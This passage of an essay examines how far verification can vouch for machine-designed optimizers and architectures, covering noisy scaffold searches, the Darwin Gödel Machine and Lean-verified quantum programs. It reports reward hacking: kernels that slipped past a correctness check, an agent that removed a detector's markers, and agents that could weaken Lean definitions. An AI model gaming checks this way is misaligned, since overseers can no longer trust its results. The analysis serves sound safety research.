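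Every automated method lost more than 10% accuracy between the 2024 questions and the 2025 questions. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but a simple handwritten scaffold that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer lost only about 5%, and it beat everything the searches had found. When the researchers reran the winning scaffolds on the 2024 questions, ten times instead of three, accuracy was lower than the searches had reported.

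Selection could account for most of the extra drop. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 60 repetitions of each question to reduce a score's standard deviation to half a point. That implies a standard deviation of at least 2.2 points for the three repetitions used in the searches. If 50 equally good scaffolds had scores this noisy, the best score would be about five points too high.

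They recommend giving every scaffold a short first test and the top fifth a longer one. They also recommend comparing how often one scaffold beats the others, not only average scores. With both changes, even random search found a scaffold that did about as well as taking the most common of ten answers.

The researchers also ran searches on problems where this kind of noise doesn't arise. In circle packing, the aim is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A computer can check from the centres and radii that no circles overlap, so a packing's score is accurate even if the search took a thousand attempts to find it.

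On nine mathematical problems of this kind, the researchers compared an elaborate code-evolution system, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple methods. In the first, they asked a language model for many separate programs and kept the best. In the second, they also showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs before asking for more. With a budget of $20 per problem, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second on six. Both methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten further optimization problems.

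ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each mathematical problem, so another run might change some of these results. But the comparison shows how easily people can credit a search system with results that come from something else. In one test, ShinkaEvolve matched its published circle-packing result in all three runs with expert hints in its prompt, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, restating the task so that the search covered more functions improved every method's results more than switching methods did.

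### Higher scores without the intended improvement

A larger test reduces the effect of luck on scores, but it doesn't stop a candidate from raising its score in an unintended way. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write GPU kernels, and reported very large speed-ups. Outside programmers soon found that some of the kernels were not fast. The system had found a weakness in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and Sakana withdrew the affected claims. Kernels have an exact specification, so outsiders could show the problem by comparing a kernel with the slow version it was meant to replace.

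An unintended gain can be harder to recognize in an architecture. *CliffSearch* (Mroueh, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models propose designs and a reviewing model scores each one for correctness and originality. In one experiment, the system redesigned the connections around the layers of a small language model that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. The starting designs had validation losses of 4.9 or more. The best design from one run had a loss of 1.69, and the winner of a second run had 0.0073.

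A loss of 0.0073 means that the model typically gave the right next character a probability of 99.3%. Shakespeare is not that predictable, and the published code suggests why the loss was so low. The model keeps four parallel copies of its internal signal, called streams, and stores them one after another. To combine the streams, the program has to regroup the numbers by their position in the text, but the winning design cuts the stored row into consecutive pieces without reordering it.

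With two streams and the text "then", the stored row is t, h, e, n, t, h, e, n. The first group contains t and h instead of the t from each stream, so the model receives the h when it should be predicting what follows t. The best design from the first run reorders the numbers correctly.

If this reading of the code is right, the winning architecture isn't causal, which would explain the near-zero loss. Mroueh and colleagues describe the result as a breakthrough. Their reviewing model gave the design five out of five for correctness after confirming, among other things, that the output had the right shape and that gradients could flow. The task's written requirements did not mention causality.

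A fresh test set would not have exposed the problem, because the leak works on any text that already exists. The researchers had already measured the loss on text kept out of training, and three runs with different random seeds agreed closely. A test or proof of causality could have caught the leak if someone had thought to require one.

A measure can lose its value once people optimize for it, a general problem known as Goodhart's law. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, argue that automated discovery is especially prone to this problem because nearly all its objectives are proxies. They wanted fast solvers for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. A computer can easily check a solution, but testing every solver on large problems would take too much computation,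 and a solver that is fast with 100 variables may be slow with 1,000.

Their system had language models write 42 objectives and gave more weight to those that agreed with the rest. On problems with 2,560 variables, a tuned baseline needed more than 38 times as many steps as the best solver. A single formula supplied by experts did even better in one run, producing a solver that could handle most problems of that size, but a second run with the same formula got no further than 640 variables. When the researchers instead rewarded only the share of 320-variable problems solved, the search made no progress on larger ones.

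Combining proxy objectives can protect against one that differs from the rest, but the researchers acknowledge that if most of them share a mistake, their agreement gives the mistake more weight.

### The Gödel machine

The idea that a self-improving system should prove a change is an improvement before making it is older than any of these searches. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) dates his first self-improvement algorithms to 1987 and the Gödel machine to 2003. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for improvements. It makes a change only after proving that the change will yield higher expected utility than continuing unchanged. Utility is an exact formula for what the designer wants.

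Suppose a machine has 1,000 seconds left to answer as many questions as it can. Its current code takes two seconds per question. New code would give the same answers in one second each but would take 100 seconds to install. Switching would produce 900 answers and keeping the current code would produce 500, so the machine can prove that it should switch. With only 150 seconds left, switching would produce 50 answers instead of 75, so it should keep the current code.

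This proof is easy because the new code does the same job faster. If the change were a new optimizer, the machine would need a mathematical model of the data it would encounter and of what training on that data would produce. A suitable model and proof are hard to get for a complicated learning system. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a proof, since a proof can be about probabilities. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that implementation was not feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived, and that later systems relaxed the requirement for proof.

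### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with benchmark tests. They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proven beneficial. For instance, giving a coding agent another tool may help it or confuse it, depending on the language model it uses.

The system starts with a simple coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps every version that can still edit code. Any version it keeps can become the parent of another, though versions with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. The language model inside the agent doesn't change.

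After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14% to 38% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. But the Polyglot figures came from at most 50 tasks, which the search had also used to compare agents. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7%, while the starting agent's score hardly changed. Chance alone gives a score on 50 tasks a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so a seven-point drop is unsurprising for an agent chosen as the best of dozens of versions.

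Much of the improvement was real, however. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the starting agent did, although the search had never tested it on them. The changes also helped when the researchers switched the agent to a different language model.

Zhang and colleagues warn that changes made only to raise a benchmark score could introduce security holes or unwanted behavior, and that repeated rewriting could make the agent's code harder to understand. They ran the agents in isolated environments and found no sign of malicious behavior. But in a side experiment on agents that falsely claim to have used tools, one agent evaded the test by removing the markers the detector relied on.

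The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two versions that scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both and ended that lineage. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a combined score for all of an agent's descendants. This is closer to the long-term comparison in the original Gödel machine, but it is still based on measurements.

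### A statistical guarantee

Wu and colleagues restored a weaker guarantee. Their Statistical Gödel Machine accepts a change only after testing it on fresh data, and it limits the probability that the system will ever accept a change that isn't an improvement. If δ is the total probability allowed, the k-th candidate to reach the test can use

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ at 5%, the first candidate has at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. These limits never total more than 5%, so trying more candidates does not weaken the guarantee, as is also true of a proof.

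Later candidates face a stricter test and need more data, but the amount grows slowly. According to a conservative formula in the paper, about 240,000 test examples are enough for a 90% chance of confirming a one-point improvement in the first candidate, and about 500,000 are enough for the hundredth.

In one numerical experiment, accepting any change that looked good on eight examples led to at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The statistical rule made no such changes in 2,000 runs, but it used about nine times as much data. Testing each change on fresh data at the ordinary 5% level did just as well in this experiment, so the fresh data mattered more than the shared limit.

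The researchers also tried the method on an image classifier, with the system proposing new learning rates. The first candidate gained 11.7 points on the images used for selection and 11.9 on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool, so the system accepted it. The second gained 0.4 points on the selection images but did very slightly worse than its parent on the new draws, so the system rejected it.

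The test accepted a trained model, not the learning rate that produced it. Wu and colleagues stress that certifying a training procedure requires new training runs. Testing a finished model took about 32 seconds, while each short training run took about 23 minutes. Comparing two procedures over 100 pairs of runs would therefore take more than three days on the same graphics card, and the result would apply only to that dataset and model.

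The method also can't correct a badly chosen objective. It would have accepted the leaking architecture from CliffSearch, because that architecture had an enormous advantage on fresh text.

Wu and colleagues describe two further systems from 2026. SEA builds a similar error limit into a larger agent system, but the safety of the whole system is unproved because the changes it makes alter the data it receives. Safe Harness has guarantees for runs of limited length, and its analysis separates the difficulty of finding improvements from the difficulty of confirming them.

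### Frozen specifications

A search can also game a proof if it can change the definitions or axioms the proof relies on. Suppose an agent is given a Lean file that defines "sorted" and must prove that a program's output is always sorted. The agent could rewrite the definition so that every list counts as sorted. Lean would accept the proof, and the theorem would keep its name. The agent could also add the desired conclusion as an axiom, which Lean would accept without proof.

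Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) had to guard against this in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*. They used teams of Gemini 4 agents at Google to design programs for quantum computers. Researchers can rarely test such programs, because the machines they need don't exist yet and ordinary computers can simulate only small or special cases. The team therefore writes a Lean file that states what the program must do and how to count the resources it uses. The agents then fill in the program, its resource count and the proofs.

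The agents can edit the files in their workspace, so a separate verifier compares each submission with a frozen copy of the specification. It checks that the theorems and the definitions behind them are unchanged, and that the proofs use only permitted axioms. People need to review only the specification, which they do before the search starts.

The agents found programs that use far fewer resources than the best earlier ones. Resource use here means the number of qubits multiplied by the number of times the program performs a certain demanding operation, which is a count that a proof can cover. It fell by a factor of 290 for computing the arcsine function, and by a factor of almost 12 for simulating how fusion fuel absorbs energy.

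The search still made use of everything the specification allowed. In the fusion problem, the program had to be accurate only for electron arrangements that physics permits, and much of the saving came from that freedom. The researchers intended this, but if they had accidentally left out a case that mattered, the agents could have exploited that gap too and still produced a valid proof.

Developers can freeze a benchmark too, by keeping the test data and scoring code where candidates can't reach them. This would stop an agent from tampering with a detector, but the leaking architecture would still have passed because it didn't tamper with anything.

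Freezing protects only what people have written down. For a quantum program, that can be the whole requirement. For an optimizer, someone could write a Lean file with a blank for the update rule and a theorem that a certain network reaches a loss below 3 on a certain dataset within 10,000 steps. An agent could in principle prove the theorem by running the training inside Lean, but that would prove only a benchmark score. A theorem that the optimizer trains future models well would need a definition of those models and their data, which nobody has.

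## How much assurance is lost, and the objections

A check can establish that a machine-designed optimizer or architecture has certain exact properties, but not that it will train good models. The argument that verification alone gives much weaker assurance for such components than for classical algorithms has four steps:

1. Checking a program justifies trust only in what its specification requires.
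2. People want a learning component to train models that do well on future tasks, and nobody has a condition for this that is free of data, checkable and sufficient.
3. So if nobody understands why a component works, trust in the models it will train has to rest on measurement.
4. Measurements on some tasks are weaker evidence about other tasks than a proof that covers every case, especially if a search picked the component because it scored well.

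As of late 2026, no one knows of an adequate condition, though a new theory could supply one. Most of the objections are about how much weaker measurement is than proof. Sadalski and colleagues accept much of the argument as it applies to their own proofs, which leave the quality of a model's answers to benchmarks.

| Component | Provable | Measured | Covered by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting routine | Right output for every list | Speed | Speed on future processors |
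| Matrix multiplication scheme | Exact product for all matrices, and a limit on rounding errors | Speed | Speed on future processors |
| GPU kernel | Same function as a simple reference program | Speed, and agreement on sample inputs | Speed on future processors |
| Backpropagation | Gradient equals the true derivative | Running time | Whether following the gradient leads to a good model |
| Optimizer | Convergence rate on a class of problems | Loss and benchmark scores on test workloads | Models at new scales, on new data or after further training |
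| Architecture | Causality, symmetry, cost, signal size | Scores of models trained with it | Behavior on inputs unlike the tests |
| Training objective | The best prediction, given unlimited data | Scores of models trained with it | What a model learns from limited data, beyond the tests |
| Training procedure | Memory limits, unbiased sampling | Scores of the finished model | Whether a run on other data would go as well |

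### Loud and silent failures

Some bad components fail in ways developers notice at once. In a large training run, the loss may shoot up or stop being a valid number. The developer then stops the run, loses some computing time and goes back to the old component. If every failure were this obvious, developers would hardly need a proof, because trying the component would be a good enough check.

In a silent failure, training looks normal but the model is worse in some way that the usual measurements don't reveal. One well-known case involved weight decay in the optimizer Adam. Weight decay should pull each weight towards zero in proportion to its size. In 2017 Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter pointed out that common software libraries added this pull to the gradient. That works for gradient descent, but Adam then divides the pull by the typical size of the weight's gradients. If two weights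 are equally large, one with gradients of about 10 gets a thousandth of the pull of one with gradients of about 0.01. The old version had trained models without any obvious trouble, but Loshchilov and Hutter showed that applying the decay separately, as AdamW does, produced models that did better on new data.

In another case, the developers of Unsloth, a fine-tuning tool, reported an error in several widely used training libraries in October 2024. When a batch was too large for memory, the libraries split it into parts, calculated the average loss per token in each part and then averaged those averages. If one part has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1, the correct average is 1.1, but this method gives 1.5. The error gave too much weight to tokens in shorter parts but did not stop the models from training.

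The batch-splitting code should have given the same gradient as the undivided batch. That is an exact specification, so an attempt to prove the code correct would have exposed the error. The weight decay code, however, correctly computed the gradient of a loss with a penalty on large weights, and Loshchilov and Hutter had to train models to show that a different formula was better.

People designed both of these components, but machine-designed ones can also fail silently. CliffSearch's leaking architecture even looked like a breakthrough. Silent changes are common, since D'Amour and colleagues found that random numbers alone can cause them. It is much less clear how often they do serious harm, and the argument's practical importance depends on that.

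### People choose classical algorithms by measurement too

LLVM's maintainers already had correct sorting routines before AlphaDev. They adopted the new ones because they were faster. So even for a sorting routine, the improvement people wanted had to be measured with a benchmark.

This is true, but a mistake about speed has limited consequences when a proof covers the output. A faster sorting routine returns the same list, but an optimizer that is "1.4 times as fast" reaches the same loss with different weights, so the user gets a different model. The timing doesn't measure how the two models differ.

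The objection does show that nobody should describe classical algorithms as fully verified.

### Designs that people could not explain

Human-designed components have the same gap. One of the clearest examples is the gated linear unit, which is used in many large language models. Each block of a transformer contains a feed-forward layer, which ordinarily multiplies its input by a matrix, applies an activation function such as ReLU, and multiplies the result by another matrix. A gated linear unit first multiplies the input by two matrices instead of one, usually applies the activation function to one of the results, and multiplies the two results together entry by entry. With a single input of 3, ReLU and all weights equal to 1, the ordinary layer outputs 3 and the gated layer outputs 9.

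In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared five gated layers with three ordinary ones. The gated layers were a third narrower, so all the models had the same number of weights. After full training, the loss on unseen text was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU, one of the gated layers. The average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, was 72.8 with ReLU and 74.6 with SwiGLU. Shazeer fine-tuned each model only once and called the results noisy, but the 1.8-point difference in SuperGLUE scores was about four times the standard deviation between runs in an earlier project.

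The paper offers no explanation of why gating helps: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Its evidence consisted entirely of losses and benchmark scores. Developers adopted the design anyway. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), modern open-source language models widely use gated linear units, particularly SwiGLU.

So when a machine takes over the design of a component, there may be no human understanding to lose. A designer's reasons can still help users predict problems, but they are sometimes wrong or incomplete, as with skip connections. A short, readable formula is probably more useful than knowing the designer's reasons. Adam's formula, for example, is enough to work out that it will interfere with weight decay. Lion, which a machine found and people simplified, can be analyzed the same way, but VeLO can't,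 because its update rule is a neural network.

Long use is a bigger advantage. By 2026 developers had been using gated layers for six years, on data and at scales that Shazeer never tested. Nobody had selected the design for doing well in those later runs, so the runs are better evidence than the original scores. But a machine-designed component can build the same record if people use it for long enough. A long record isn't a guarantee, since the weight decay problem persisted through years of use.

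How fast new designs arrive may matter most. A developer who replaces one component a year has only one with less than a year's use. If AI agents replace a different component every month, the developer has 12 such components, which form 66 pairs that might interact badly. When a silent failure appears, it will be much harder to trace. An automated search also tries far more candidates than people do, which makes it more likely that the winner's result was partly luck.

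So the objection is right that the gap comes from what these components do, whoever designs them. Machine design widens the gap when people can't read the resulting rules, or when the rules change faster than people can gain experience with them.

### Representative workloads as verification

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Barbarians at the Gate* that for some problems, verification simply means running a new algorithm on representative workloads and measuring the result. They use language models to rewrite parts of computer systems, such as schedulers and load balancers, then test each version in a simulator or on the real system and build on the best. One search found a method for redistributing the parts of a mixture-of-experts model across GPUs, and it ran five times as fast as the best known method. Most of their case studies took a few hours and cost no more than tens of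 dollars. The same approach might work for optimizers, which are also easy to run and measure.

However, the researchers set conditions that large training runs don't meet. They recommend the approach for problems where the change is isolated and the evaluation is reliable and takes few resources. For the evaluation to be reliable, it must be easy to tell which of two solutions performs better and whether they produce the same outputs. This is true of load balancers because every copy of a service gives the same answer, so a bad load balancer makes users wait longer but doesn't change what they receive. Much of the assurance here comes from the exact condition on the output, as it did for AlphaDev. A new optimizer can't meet that condition because people want it to produce different weights from the old one.

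The other obstacle is that a search may need hundreds or thousands of evaluations, each of which can take a lot of compute or time. The researchers give training across thousands of GPUs as an example of an evaluation that takes too much compute. Even weight compression could take more than 12 hours per round, so a thousand rounds in sequence could take more than 500 days. Developers therefore test new optimizers mostly on small models, which may not represent the large ones they want to train. An optimizer also affects every weight in the model, even if its code is only a few lines long.

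Measurement can go wrong even for computer systems. In one of the case studies, the researchers tested candidate schedulers for cheap cloud machines that are available only some of the time. They used a single pattern of availability, and the resulting scheduler did worse on other patterns. In another project, some programs scored well by skipping a stage of the evaluation. The researchers recommend more varied workloads, several kinds of measurement and tests designed to catch cheating, which is good advice for optimizers too.

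The objection holds for routine jobs. Suppose a bank retrains the same small fraud detector every night on the latest month of transactions. It can compare two optimizers on data from hundreds of past nights, and tomorrow's data will probably be similar. Measurement may be all the assurance the bank needs. But a company about to train its largest model so far, on new data, has no comparable set of past runs.

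### Testing the trained model instead

People use the trained model, not the optimizer that produced it. If the model passes its evaluations, perhaps it doesn't matter whether anyone can verify the optimizer.

This is the most practical of the objections, because testers examine the model that people will use and no longer have to guess how an optimizer will perform in a future training run. A few thousand questions are enough to measure the model's accuracy closely, and testing can also catch failures that the training loss doesn't reveal.

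But it catches them only if somebody tests for them. Suppose a new architecture makes a model memorize more of its training text word for word, while its accuracy stays the same or improves. A test for memorization would expose the change, but a developer whose earlier models rarely memorized text might not run one. Developers choose their tests largely from experience with earlier models, and a new component can make that experience out of date.

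Rare behavior is also hard to find by testing. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 requests, a test with 3,000 typical requests has a 97% chance of missing it. In a service that handles a million requests a day, it would happen about ten times daily.

Comparing models can help. A developer could train one model with the old component and another with the new one, run both on the same huge set of inputs, and look at where they disagree. This doesn't require knowing the right answers, so the set can be much larger than an ordinary benchmark. But two models trained with the same component also disagree somewhat because training uses random numbers, so the developer needs to train at least one more model to estimate how much disagreement is normal. For the largest models, the extra training runs would be very expensive.

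People also have to invent the tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recently asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. If AI systems become good at designing components before they become good at designing evaluations, components may change faster than people can work out what to test.

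Developers should test the finished model in any case. Testing gives them more assurance about that model than the optimizer's record does, but the assurance still rests on measurement, and they have to repeat the tests for each new model.

### Better theory

AI systems settled the Riemann hypothesis and the exponent of matrix multiplication within weeks of each other in late 2026. They might soon supply the missing theory of learning components too, which would make the gap temporary.

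Gated linear units are a good example of what such a theory could add. Lyu and colleagues explained part of their success six years after Shazeer's paper. Their analysis uses a known bound,

loss after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × starting loss

where κ, the condition number, compares how fast the network learns the easiest and the hardest patterns in the data. If κ is 100, the bound takes 459 steps to fall to 1% of the starting loss. If κ is 10, it takes 44. Lyu and colleagues show that gating reduces κ from the order of n/d to the order of n/d², where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of values in each. The result covers networks with two layers and random inputs, in a simplified setting where the network is very wide and its weights barely move during training.

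They also tested larger models, including GPT-2. When gated and ordinary models had the same training loss, they also had about the same loss on new data. This suggests that gating mainly speeds up training, which is reassuring to anyone worried about silent failures. But this evidence is again a measurement, and average loss can stay the same while a model's behavior on particular inputs changes.

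Queiruga gives a different explanation in *Divine Benevolence is an x²*. A gated layer can multiply its input by itself, as in the example that turned 3 into 9. When a network has to reconstruct a function, this makes the loss fall in proportion to P⁻³ instead of P⁻², where P is the number of weights. Doubling P then cuts the loss by a factor of eight instead of four. This explanation concerns how well a network of a given size can fit a function, while the other concerns how quickly it learns. Both could be right, and it is unclear how much each contributes in a large language model.

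AI systems could probably produce results like these much faster than people have. But a useful theorem about training would still need an assumption about the data. If someone proved that a certain optimizer trains the best model whenever the text has some statistical property, developers would have to measure whether their next dataset has that property. This would be real progress, because checking a dataset could take far less compute than training a model on it, but part of the assurance would still depend on measurement.

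### More regular designs

Another hope is that AI systems will produce designs that are easier to check. In *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, Sankaralingam (2026), who works at Nvidia, proposes that AI systems should generate and evaluate thousands of computer chip designs a week. Sankaralingam answers the worry that these would contain subtle bugs by arguing that they may be easier to verify than human designs, because they tend to be more regular and rely less on clever but fragile tricks. An AI system can build a chip mostly from parts that engineers have already verified, and engineers can then check the circuit against its specification. The AI system can also state the reasoning behind each design, which makes the assumptions easier to examine.

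Sankaralingam adds that people make mistakes too, and mentions the division bug in Intel's Pentium processor. That bug also shows how chips differ from training. The faulty Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and returned about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, so anyone could prove the chip wrong with a single long division. If a new optimizer trains a slightly worse model than it should, no such calculation can prove it, because nobody knows what the right model is.

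Building from verified parts doesn't solve this problem. Regular designs could make structural properties such as causality easier to prove. But layers that worked well in other models may work badly together, and nobody has a rule for deriving a network's quality from the quality of its parts.

Even for chips, performance has to be measured. Sankaralingam acknowledges that simulators are imperfect and that a badly chosen objective can favor designs that do well on benchmarks but not in use. Sankaralingam suggests using data from chips in service to correct the simulators and objectives, and introducing one new feature per generation. Developers of training systems could also introduce new components one at a time, which would make silent failures easier to trace but give up some of the speed that makes automated design attractive.

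### What AI research is speeding up

How soon AI could close the gap depends on which kinds of research it accelerates. In November 2026, after 11 weeks of work at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

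Summaries of the finding can easily omit its restriction to well-specified tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes capabilities as advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate, without mentioning the restriction. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) includes it and notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work.

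The public case for the estimate also rests largely on benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the rest of the case.

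Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities needed for AI research were also getting harder to measure. In Newsroom America's account of that update, models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check but were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. A computer can check a proof of a theorem about an optimizer, so AI systems may soon produce many such theorems. But deciding what a theorem would have to guarantee about future models takes judgment, and a proof checker can't check whether that decision is a good one.
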